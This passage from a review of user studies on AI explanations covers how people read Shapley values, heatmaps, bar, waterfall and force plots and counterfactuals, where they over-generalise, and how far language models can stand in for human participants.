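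In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) checked whether such scores predict how people respond to eight versions of Shapley values. The versions differ mainly in their baseline, which is what they put in place of an absent feature. In the study, 37 people made 3,735 decisions about whether a case was risky, for example whether a card payment was fraudulent. They saw the model's risk score for each case. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences about those features. Five participants were professional fraud analysts and many of the others knew machine learning well, so these were not typical lay readers.

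None of the eight versions reliably made the decisions more accurate. Several made people more confident, and the largest effect raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent. People most often found the explanations clear when the method filled in each absent feature independently, using the data, and least often when it replaced absent features with zero.

The computed scores did not predict these responses. The versions that people found confusing included the one that concentrated credit most strongly on a few features, and people tended to be less confident with sparser explanations. Developers who choose a method by its sparsity could therefore choose one that readers like less.

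The study's accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out that explanations moderately improve or worsen such decisions. The study also measured whether people judged the cases correctly, not whether they understood the model. A person can fully understand why a model flagged a payment as suspicious and still not know whether the payment is fraudulent.

### Separating people, questions and methods

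Researchers can use a *comprehension check* before a study begins to test whether participants understand the task. Baer and colleagues excluded people who failed such a check twice. They did this before assigning anyone to a group, so the exclusions could not make the groups differ. Waterschoot and colleagues used attention checks during their study and removed 19 of 290 people. These precautions improve the data, but they can make explanations look easier to understand than they are, because some people who fail a check would have misread the explanation too.

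Researchers must also decide whether each person sees one type of explanation or several. Baer and colleagues showed each person only one type, a *between-person* design, which prevents people from carrying over what they learned from a good explanation to a bad one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a *within-person* design, showing the same people different versions in random order. This removes differences in general ability from the comparison. It is also the only way to find out whether different people do better with different explanations.

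A *mixed model* is a statistical model that separates these influences. Dinu and colleagues used one of the form

log-odds of a correct answer = α(person) + β(question) + effect of the explanation and other conditions

The first term is higher for people who do well overall, and the second is higher for easy questions. In their data, the second term varied more than the first. Researchers who use only one or two examples can therefore mistake an easy question for a good explanation. In their model, an explanation has the same effect on everyone with similar characteristics, and each participant saw only one type of explanation, so the model could not show whether individuals need different types.

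Researchers need several answers from each person to detect differences between people. With two yes-or-no questions, a quarter of people who guess get both right and another quarter get both wrong, so they appear to differ widely even though they are all guessing. Twenty questions greatly reduce the effect of luck, but of 50 people who guess on all 20, about three will still get at least 14 right.

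The results of Baer and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much of the variation in people's accuracy was due to luck. If everyone had guessed, the standard deviation would have been 11.2 percentage points. At 55 per cent overlap it was 12.5 points, so luck could explain most of the variation. With fully correct heatmaps it was 23.7 points. If all the curves were equally difficult, real differences between people account for about 21 per cent of the variance at 55 per cent overlap and 85 per cent with fully correct heatmaps. The 85 per cent would have fallen to about 37 per cent if each person had answered only two questions.

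The same problem affects claims that people interpret explanations differently. If half the participants say that "+1 for cough" means one thing and half say another, each person may have a stable interpretation, or they may all be guessing. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by asking each person several similar questions. If people also differ in which type of explanation suits them, researchers need to ask each person several questions about every type.

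Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected about 100 decisions per person. If these were evenly spread, each person made roughly 11 decisions with each version of the explanation and 11 with the control. That may be enough to see whether different people found different versions clear. The researchers report effects averaged across people, but they have published the individual responses, so others could check.

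### Language models in place of participants

Researchers have begun to use language models as simulated participants in studies. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. The models' answers matched people's more or less closely depending on the model and on settings such as memory. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the comparison to 14 models and five studies of explanations, and finds that agreement with human results varies by model and task. A developer with a new task therefore cannot know in advance how far to trust the simulated answers.

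Language models can be poor substitutes for people in these tests. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and language models predict how another language model would answer a yes-or-no question. Both saw that model's answer to a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The explanations raised the accuracy of the 28 human participants from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. They raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, although these two averages cover more explanations than the people saw. On the questions people answered, a language model gave the same answer as they did only about 60 per cent of the time, while random answers would match about half the time.

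A developer who relied on the language models would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful. The people seem to have made a similar mistake, since their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. More capable models may not solve the problem, because a model that uses explanations better may resemble a lay reader even less.

There is even less evidence for feature attributions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) turned attributions into sentences and tested them only on a language model. Naming the most influential sentence in a text improved the model's predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming single words hardly helped. But when they instead used the explanations to train a smaller model, the results for attributions disagreed with the first test. Hong and Roth leave open how closely either result would match human understanding.

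Simulated answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with the explanation. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) lists the assigned persona, the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the options and the format of the response. People are sensitive to some of these too, but not necessarily in the same way. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers diverged from people's, even when the model had been trained on data from psychology experiments. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) found that a language model did not accurately simulate the behaviour of their 30 participants.

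Language models are more useful for improving a study before people take part. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes how researchers can read the models' reasoning to find questions that different groups might interpret differently, then revise those questions before giving them to human participants. Simulation is least suitable for measuring how much people disagree, because simulated answers can have the right average but the wrong spread. To check the spread, researchers would need human data, which would already show how much people disagree.

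### An illustrative test for interactions

None of the experiments above was designed to show whether readers understand a feature interaction. The short test below illustrates how an experiment might do so, but no one has validated it.

A model predicts train delays from two features, snow and a staff shortage. Snow alone causes a delay of 4 minutes, a staff shortage alone causes 2, and both together cause 12. With a normal day as the baseline, snow adds 4 minutes if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 7. The staff shortage adds 2 or 8, so its Shapley value is 5. Participants see this explanation of one day's prediction: "Predicted delay: 12 minutes. Snow: +7. Staff shortage: +5. Compared with a day with neither."

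They then answer four questions. The table shows the answers they would give if they added the scores, thought both causes were necessary, thought either cause was enough for the full delay, or knew the rule and applied it.

| Question | Adds the scores | Both necessary | Either enough | Applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the delay with snow and full staff? | 7 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| How long is the delay with a staff shortage and no snow? | 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
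| How many minutes would clearing the snow save on this day? | 7 | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| How long is the delay with neither? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last question checks whether participants are paying attention, since everyone should give the same answer. The other questions distinguish four ways of thinking about the model, so a wrong answer also indicates how the participant thinks the model works.

Three groups would take the test. The first would see only the scores. Many rules could produce these scores, so this group should be able to answer "cannot tell", and any number they give instead would reveal an assumption. The second would see the scores and the rule, which makes 4, 2 and 10 the correct answers. The third would see only the rule. If the third group did better than the second, the scores would have misled people who had all the information they needed.

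The test also needs an additive version, in which snow always adds 7 minutes and a staff shortage always adds 5. The explanation is the same, but adding the scores now gives the correct answers. Without this version, researchers could mistake a participant who always suspects an interaction for one who can tell when features interact.

Each person should answer questions about perhaps a dozen such models with different stories and numbers. Half of the models should be additive, and in some of the others the second cause should reduce the effect of the first, as in the sickness score. Researchers could then compare each person's answers on one half of the stories with those on the other. If mostly the same people add the scores in both halves, they read attributions consistently, at least within one session. Repeating the test a few weeks later would show whether this lasts.

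## Whether presentation changes how important a feature seems

Many explanations show scores as colours or bars, so readers have to judge their size by eye and are more likely to misread them than a printed number such as "+7". If they misjudge the scores, they may disagree about which features matter before they consider how the features interact.

### Coloured words

Explanations of text models are often heatmaps, in which a stronger colour marks a word with a higher score. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people perceive the scores as the colours show them. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews. The researchers told the workers that the colours explained how an AI had judged whether the reviews were positive or negative. The workers rated how important one word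 in each sentence had been to the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers, not an AI, had set the scores. They chose at random how red each word was, and chose again for each participant, so a word's colour was unrelated to its length or meaning. Anyone who judged by colour alone would have given equally red words the same rating.

Colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Words got higher ratings in short sentences than in long ones, and strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. If two words were equally red, the one in a sentence with many redder words got a lower rating. Ratings rose gradually during the experiment.

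Some participants explained their ratings. One gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why punctuation would be important. Another counted four shades in a sentence and gave the third darkest a 3.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking AI, then with 60 people and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length influenced the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length influenced them in the two studies that used random colours, but not in the one that used real scores. Positive or negative meaning influenced them only in the first study, and it was not tested in the German study, so this effect is much less certain.

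### Separating the influences

A long, red, emotional word in a short sentence could get a high rating for any of several reasons. To separate them, Schuff and colleagues used a *generalised additive mixed model*, which treats each rating as the result of a continuous impression of importance that researchers cannot observe directly. In simplified form,

impression = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + a(person) + b(person) × colour + noise

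The software estimates the shape of each curve *f* from the ratings, keeping it flat unless the data support another shape. As in other mixed models, *a* allows for each person's general level, while *b* is higher for people whose ratings respond more strongly to colour. The full model also has terms for individual sentences and for pairs of influences, such as colour and word length. Estimated cut points turn the impression into a rating. In the English study, an impression between 5.15 and 7.10 became a 5, and one between 7.10 and 9.22 became a 6.

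The curve f₂ shows how ratings change with word length when the colour, the person and the other measured influences stay the same. If length had no effect, the curve would be flat, so researchers can detect a distortion without deciding which rating is correct for a particular shade of red.

However, the experiment randomised only the colours. Long words differ from short ones in other ways, and the statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes. A better test of whether length itself matters would be to change how the words are displayed without changing the words themselves.

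### Bars and corrected colours

The 60 people in the third study rated 50 sentences with an ordinary heatmap, 50 with bars and 50 with corrected colours. In a heatmap, a long word gets a larger patch of colour than a short one with the same score. The bars had the same width for every word and stood apart from the text. With bars, the perceived importance of a word did not vary with its length, which suggests that the larger patch of colour had caused the word-length effect in heatmaps.

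The colour-correction program used the statistical model from the English study to predict how important each word's colour would make it seem, both in its actual sentence and in a fixed reference context. If the prediction for the actual sentence was higher, the program made the word paler, and if it was lower, redder. Because each change affected how the other words compared, the program went through the sentence repeatedly. According to the statistical model's own estimates, this removed 84 to 100 per cent of the bias in three example sentences.

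The test with people was less encouraging. The correction removed the upward drift in ratings over time, but it replaced the word-length effect with a different one that distorted ratings just as much. Neither method removed most of the other effects. Even with bars, which had a fixed top and bottom, ratings depended on how a word's score ranked in its sentence.

Correcting the colours also makes the display worse for anyone who would have read the original ones accurately, because the colours no longer match the scores. The program averages its predictions over the 50 people in the English study, so it can correct only for an average reader.

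### "New" and "York"

A heatmap gives each word its own colour even if the words affect the model's output only in combination. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether readers judge each word separately or whether, for example, a strong colour on "New" makes "York" seem more important too.

In the first experiment, 64 Mechanical Turk workers rated randomly coloured words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. In the second, 36 others rated words coloured according to their SHAP values in a fact-checking language model. The researchers counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often, as in "ice hockey" or "Air Force". They then added the difference in colour between each rated word and its neighbours to the kind of statistical model described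 above.

| Neighbouring word | Effect with random colours | Effect with SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| On the left, same phrase | Pulls the rating towards its own score if the rated word has a moderate colour | None found |
| On the right, same phrase | None found | Pulls the rating towards its own score if the rated word has a weak colour, and pushes it away if the colour is moderate |
| On the left, not in the phrase | Pushes the rating away from its own score | None found |
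| On the right, not in the phrase | Pushes the rating away from its own score | None found |

With random colours, in the phrase "New York since", a strongly coloured "New" would make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, while a strongly coloured "since" would make it seem less important. With SHAP values, the colour of "York" affected the rating of "New" instead. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that the results differed because SHAP values in a sentence depend on one another, unlike random scores.

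When colours were random, neighbouring words had little effect on how important a word seemed. In the published charts, a left neighbour in the same phrase changes a word's perceived importance by up to about one unit, while strengthening the word's own colour from a quarter to three quarters of the maximum changes it by about 5 to 6.5 units. In the earlier English study, one step on the seven-point scale covered about two units, so if the steps were similar here, a neighbour changed the rating by at most about half a step. The charts for SHAP values show a larger neighbour effect, about 2.5 units, but this estimate is less certain because it comes from only 36 people and the SHAP values did not cover the range of colours evenly.

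The evidence that neighbours matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular direction of effect. The pull from "New" to "York" was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and not significant (p = 0.08) when the researchers used a different measure of how strongly two words belong together. The reversal with SHAP values is another reason for caution. Jacovi and colleagues describe the study as a proof that such effects exist in one common setting.

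Treating "New York" as a unit makes sense if the model does too. But the random colours contained no information about any model, so readers' tendency to group the words must have come from their knowledge of English. Readers could therefore imagine a joint effect where the model has none, and the same habit would not help them notice an interaction between words at opposite ends of a sentence. If the phrase matters as a whole, an explanation could give it one score instead of leaving readers to combine two colours. Jacovi and colleagues also question whether text explanations should keep using single words as their units.

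### Bars, waterfalls and force plots

Explanations of models that use tabular data rarely need coloured text, but designers still have to choose a chart. A bar chart draws every score as a bar starting at zero. A *waterfall plot* starts each bar where the previous one ended, so that the bars lead from the baseline to the prediction. A *force plot* puts all the scores in a single row, with positive scores on one side of the prediction and negative scores on the other.

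*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared the three charts with 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person used two of the charts to answer questions about the predicted price of a house in Boston. They had to find the most important features, say whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and work out the combined effect of several scores.

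People did about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even though waterfall plots are meant to show how scores add up and some questions tested this. The odds of answering the basic questions correctly were about half as high with force plots as with bar charts. This disadvantage appeared mainly when people used the force plot before any other chart.

Collaris and colleagues thought that some odd design choices might be to blame. For example, SHAP's waterfall plots run from bottom to top, and its force plots put positive scores on the left. The researchers tested revised versions on 279 other people, but the changes did not clearly help, and the force plot's weakness was less evident in this test. They tentatively recommend bar charts, mainly because these are simpler and work as well as waterfall plots.

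An experiment with loan decisions gives less reason to avoid force plots. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, divided 438 mostly non-expert participants among six displays. They kept the features' scores and order the same wherever possible, so that the displays would differ mainly in design. Average comprehension scores were 41.2 for LIME's bar charts, 39.7 for waterfall plots and 38.7 for force plots. The average was 23.5 for the two displays that left readers to infer how much each feature mattered.

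Whether an explanation states the scores therefore seems to matter much more than which of these charts it uses. The two experiments may have produced different results for force plots because the house-price model's twelve features make a more crowded row than the loan model's five.

### Changing scales and close decisions

Readers who can compare the bars in one chart may still make mistakes when they compare two charts. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) gave 46 technically trained people explanations, from either SHAP or LIME, of a model that classified homes as low, medium or high in price. Participants studied three cases with explanations, then answered questions about how the features influenced the predictions for two new cases.

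The model was more confident about one of the new cases than the other. The less certain case lay near a *decision boundary*, where a small change in the features can change the predicted class. Correct answers earned two points and wrong answers lost one. The 22 SHAP users averaged 8.18 points on the clear case and 5.55 on the one near the boundary, while the 24 LIME users' scores did not differ significantly between the two cases.

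There was only one case of each kind, so something other than the boundary may have made the second case harder. Lack of practice probably wasn't the reason, because participants answered the questions about the clear case first. When the researchers asked 20 participants, 15 said the clear case was harder, apparently because they were still learning to use the charts. None of those 15 answered the questions about the other case correctly.

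SHAP's charts also changed their scale from case to case, so the software drew long bars even when all the scores were small. Eight SHAP users said that this had misled them or that they had needed extra time to find the real contributions. Jalali and colleagues recommend a fixed scale, so that equal bars mean equal scores in every chart. But a fixed scale can make scores hard to tell apart when they are all small, so printed numbers would still be useful.

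### Charts and sentences

Designers can also put the scores into words. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested this with QCancer, an algorithm that predicts a patient's risk of cancer. They showed explanations of invented patients' risk to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP values in a chart. Half also saw left-out effects in a chart, and the other half saw them in sentences, such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111% (relative to no indigestion)".

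In one example, a 65-year-old smoker had trouble swallowing, indigestion and loss of appetite. Her predicted risk was 31.9 per cent. Her explanation listed how much that risk would change without each of six factors, and these effects sum to about 108 percentage points. The risk factors reinforce one another, so removing any one would remove much of the risk. Each effect is correct, but a reader who added them up would get an impossible total. SHAP values are additive, so hers could not total more than 31.9 points.

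Most participants could find the largest score, with 72 per cent of the public and 86 per cent of the students correctly naming the most important feature in at least three of four cases. Far fewer knew what the scores meant, although each explanation came with a description. When choosing among four definitions, a typical member of the public had roughly a 32 per cent chance of picking the right one for SHAP and a 24 per cent chance for left-out effects. For students, the chances were about 24 and 39 per cent. Only the students' result for left-out effects was reliably better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

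Participants' ratings of their own understanding depended partly on the format. Members of the public rated their understanding at 6.55 out of 10 for left-out effects in sentences, 5.49 for the same effects in a chart and 5.62 for SHAP charts. The students rated the two formats for left-out effects almost the same. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP values in sentences, because they saw no simple wording faithful to the method. They also did not test whether sentences helped people recognise the correct definition, so sentences may have made the explanations feel clearer without making them easier to understand.

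The same doubt applies to text that accompanies a chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) had a language model write explanations of charts and heatmaps and showed them to 128 people. The text raised self-rated understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, most among people with the least experience of such charts. It also raised trust in the predictions from 3.76 to 4.01. But the researchers did not test comprehension, and some of the text could have raised trust for other reasons. One explanation, for example, mentioned that heatmaps had made factory inspectors more accurate.

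### Which distortions readers share

The word-length effect is the distortion that designers can most likely correct for everyone. Jacovi and colleagues found it again in both of their experiments, so it has now appeared in five, but they did not find the sentence-length effect again. The statistical models fit one word-length curve to all participants, so they cannot show whether the effect is equally strong for everyone. Even so, bars of equal width remove its cause for all readers, however strongly it affects them. A fixed scale should also work for everyone, because it removes the misleading change in bar length. Correcting colours for an average reader is riskier, because it helps only readers whose errors resemble the average.

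Readers differ in how they turn a colour into a rating. The statistical model in the English study by Schuff and colleagues could give each person a different general rating level and a different response to colour, and it used nearly all of that freedom. It could also give each sentence a different level, but it used almost none of that freedom. Some of the variation between people may only reflect how they use a seven-point scale. Two people who rate the same red word 4 and 6 may still agree that it is the most important word in the sentence.

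Prior beliefs are harder to correct for. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the influence of these beliefs varies more from person to person and that a correction would have to be adapted to each reader, but they have not tested one. In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues noticed that participants relied on what they already knew about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. Renaming works in an experiment, but a patient has to know which symptom a score belongs to.

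In the first experiment by Collaris and colleagues, lasting differences between participants explained about 18 per cent of the variation in correct answers, compared with 14 per cent for the chart, the type of question and the order combined. Yet self-reported visual skills, cognitive skills and knowledge of AI did little to predict which chart suited whom. The researchers conclude that their advice applies to all users, but everyone in their sample had a degree, so that conclusion is too broad. Their results suggest that some people read all these charts better than others, and that giving each person a different chart would do little to narrow the gap.

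## Whether readers infer more than an attribution says

A reader can read every score in an attribution correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. For example, a lender may see that self-employment raised one applicant's predicted risk of default by 15 percentage points, then assume that the model adds 15 points for every self-employed applicant, even though the attribution describes only that one prediction.

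Researchers make similar mistakes. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions. One is that a feature caused a prediction. Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. The third is that a feature with a higher score matters more in the world and not just in the model, for example as a cause of disease.

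### From one applicant to the next

The lender's mistake is easiest to see in a small invented model that predicts the risk of default from two features.

| | Salaried | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| No savings | 20% | 60% |
| Savings | 10% | 10% |

If the four groups are equally common, the average risk is 25 per cent. Ana is self-employed and has no savings, so her predicted risk is 60 per cent. If we first learn that she is self-employed, the expected risk rises from 25 to 35 per cent. If we already know she has no savings, learning that she is self-employed raises it from 40 to 60 per cent. The SHAP value of self-employment is the average of these two increases, +15 percentage points, and her lack of savings gets the remaining +20.

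Ben is also self-employed, but he has savings, and his predicted risk is 10 per cent. As with Ana, learning first that he is self-employed raises the expected risk from 25 to 35 per cent. If we already know that he has savings, learning that he is self-employed changes nothing, because the model gives everyone with savings a risk of 10 per cent. His self-employment therefore gets +5, and his savings get −20. A lender who knew that Ben's savings get −20 but assumed that his self-employment gets +15, as Ana's does, would predict 25 + 15 − 20 = 20 per cent, twice the model's prediction.

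The two scores differ because each is the main effect of self-employment plus half of the interaction, and the interaction differs between Ana and Ben. The main effect is 35 − 25 = +10 for every self-employed applicant. The interaction is what remains of a prediction after subtracting the average and both main effects. It is 60 − 25 − 10 − 15 = +10 for Ana and 10 − 25 − 10 + 15 = −10 for Ben. The scores for self-employment are therefore 10 + 5 = 15 for Ana and 10 − 5 = 5 for Ben.

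In an additive model the interaction is zero for everybody, so all self-employed applicants would get the same score for being self-employed, and the lender could safely carry it from one to another. Readers who do this are treating the model as additive, whether or not they realise it, and they can't tell from Ana's explanation alone whether they are right. A second explanation can help, because if two applicants get different scores for the same value of a feature, as Ana and Ben do, that is a sign that the feature interacts with something.

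### Building a picture of a model from single cases

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, watched people try to work out how a model behaved from explanations of individual predictions. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default. Red cells marked features that raised the risk, blue cells marked those that lowered it, and pointing at a cell showed its SHAP value. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's risk by 7 percentage points from an average of 32 per cent. Participants could also load other applications, or invent an applicant and see the model's prediction.

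Forty people did the study on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers did it online. At several stages, both groups rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effects of particular values and any interactions.

| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
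|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After predicting the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their own test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group felt they understood more after seeing the explanations, but after seeing their test results they felt they understood less than before they had seen any explanation. The test had eight questions. In six, people predicted the model's output for a new applicant by choosing one of five ranges, and in two they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. After exploring the explanations, people with a moderator got 2.85 right on average and the online group got 2.66, about one more than the 1.86 expected from guessing.

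Chromik and colleagues interpret the falling ratings as an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to believe one understands how something works better than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion and memory, describes their method. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then explained in writing, step by step, how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain the mechanisms. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

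One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work together, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Someone who can use a tin opener may feel that they understand how it works. Chromik and colleagues expected SHAP values to cause a similar confusion. A person who knows which features a model uses, and how they affected a few predictions, may feel that they know how the model reaches all its predictions.

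The fall in ratings is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because no group went through the same stages without SHAP values. A poor test result would probably lower anyone's rating. Writing a description, which exposed the illusion in the original experiments, lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, which spent longer on it. Most of the online group lowered their ratings only when they saw how many answers they got wrong. The low test scores are better evidence that people had not learned the model's behaviour, however well they read the individual cells.

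Six of the people who worked with a moderator thought aloud, which showed how they generalised. One looked for rules that always applied. Another decided that credit history affected the risk regardless of the other features, then loaded more applications and found an exception. Some remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that if a few dependents changed the risk in one direction, more dependents must change it further, and they called the model illogical when they found exceptions.

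All six participants noticed that features interacted, often because one cell had an unusually strong colour, but they tended to over- or underestimate how much the interactions mattered. They also struggled to tell whether an odd case was a rare exception or part of a pattern. Six people are too few to show how common each mistake is. But they had 16 explanations on the screen, could load more, and could test their ideas on invented applicants, whereas a patient or loan applicant usually has one explanation and no way to test anything.

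### Stated and unspecified information

To measure this kind of over-reading, researchers have to ask questions whose answers are not in the explanation. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025) did so in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. They distinguish the information in an explanation from *unspecified information*, which is not in the explanation, though readers may think it is.

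The participants saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease: a bar chart of feature importance; a decision surface, which maps how one person's prediction would change if two features varied; a counterfactual explanation; and the model itself, shown as an equation or a decision tree. The models were simple enough for the researchers to be sure that every explanation was accurate, so a false conclusion could not have come from an inaccurate explanation.

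For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. The bar chart, for example, showed whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index (BMI) and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because its bars gave the size of each feature's influence and not its direction.

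| Explanation | Correct on stated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | About 27% |

(The approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients.)

On questions that the feature-importance chart could not answer, people did worse than if they had guessed among the three answers, which would have made them right a third of the time. This was partly because they rarely chose "cannot infer", which was the correct answer to four of the eight questions but was chosen fewer than two times on average. People were reluctant to choose it with all four explanations, so this does not explain why they did better with counterfactuals.

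Some people may also have relied on general knowledge, as participants did in Jalali and colleagues' trial. Many people know that a high BMI is bad for health, so they could call the statement about BMI true without looking at the chart.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that easily understood explanations are also easily misinterpreted. Feature importance fits this pattern when compared with counterfactuals, which people found harder to understand but over-read less. The model itself fits less well, because people understood it worst but did not recognise its limits significantly better than those of feature importance. Four explanations, each with its own questions, are not enough to establish a general rule. The evidence is stronger that understanding the stated information gave little protection against over-reading, since people who did well on questions about that information were not significantly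 better at recognising what the explanations left out.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72.4 for questions about stated information and 66.7 for questions about unspecified information, a small drop considering how much less accurate the latter answers were. With feature importance, confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of question. Participants who drew an unsupported conclusion from the feature-importance chart were also significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer".

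Unsure people choosing "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know" can explain little of that last result, because the less confident participants chose it 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.88 for all participants. The overconfidence matters because a reader who feels sure has no reason to look for more information.

The importance scores in this study described the whole model, while an attribution describes one prediction. The participants used facts about the model to draw conclusions about what would happen to a person, whereas the lenders in the loan study drew conclusions about the model from single applicants. Readers apparently over-generalise in both directions.

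### Telling readers where an explanation stops

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found in interviews that giving readers the information they are looking for is often not enough. Nine people without training in machine learning saw three explanations of why a model gave a score of 31 out of 100 to someone applying for a higher credit limit. The explanations were a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curves. ICE curves show how one applicant's score would change if a single feature varied and the others stayed the same.

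All nine participants correctly read from the SHAP values which features mattered most and whether each had raised or lowered the score. Four also assumed that the values showed what would happen if a feature increased. One of them reasoned that features with negative contributions must have low values, so the applicant needed to increase them. That could be bad advice, because an applicant who has used most of their available credit may get a negative contribution for it, and using more would be unlikely to help.

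The ICE curves show the effect of increasing a feature, but only for the applicant they describe. All nine participants assumed that the same curves would apply to other applicants. In the invented loan model, Ana's curve would show her risk rising from 20 to 60 per cent if she went from a salaried job to self-employment, while Ben's would be flat. Wrongly applying one person's result to another therefore does not depend on the difficulty of Shapley values, since people do it even with a chart that directly shows the effect of a change.

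Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. One participant had judged the features' importance from the curves, which cannot show importance. When the SHAP values seemed to agree, the participant took this as proof that the method was valid. A chatbot that found the right explanation for each question did not reliably help either, because it never told people why their original conclusion was unsupported.

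The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it cannot, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. For example, if someone looking at ICE curves asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curves show how the score responds to changes in a feature, not how much each feature contributed to the current score, and then shows the SHAP values. The design draws on research on correcting misconceptions, which has found that people learn more when a text explains why a belief is wrong and offers an alternative than when it gives only the correct information.

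An online experiment with 316 people compared six conditions. Half the participants saw SHAP values and half saw ICE curves, and each half was split into three groups. The first group saw only the explanation, with a short note about what it showed. The second could also ask a chatbot questions, and the chatbot told them when a question could not be answered from the explanation and why. The third used the full Navigator. Everyone with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

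The researchers then removed access to the chatbots and asked all participants ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Condition | SHAP values: answerable questions | SHAP values: unanswerable questions | ICE curves: unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% correct | 28.7% correct | 16.4% correct |
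| Chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With SHAP values alone, people gave an unsupported answer to 71 per cent of the unanswerable questions. Explaining the limits reduced this to 50 per cent, and the full Navigator reduced it to 34 per cent. With ICE curves, the rate fell from 84 to 66 and then to 39 per cent. All the reductions were statistically significant.

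(The paper also reports overall accuracy with SHAP values of 49.3 per cent for the explanation alone and 76.0 per cent for the Navigator. These figures do not match the results in the table, which imply 44.3 and 71.6 per cent. The improvement is about 27 percentage points either way.)

The chatbots may have taught some people simply to be suspicious. More than three quarters of the questions people asked were ones the explanation could not answer, so they repeatedly heard about its limits. A person who always answered "cannot tell" would have scored 60 per cent overall, better than the average for either group that saw only the explanation. But that person would have got every answerable question wrong, and the groups with chatbots also did better on those questions, at least with SHAP values, so they had learned something about what the explanation could and could not answer.

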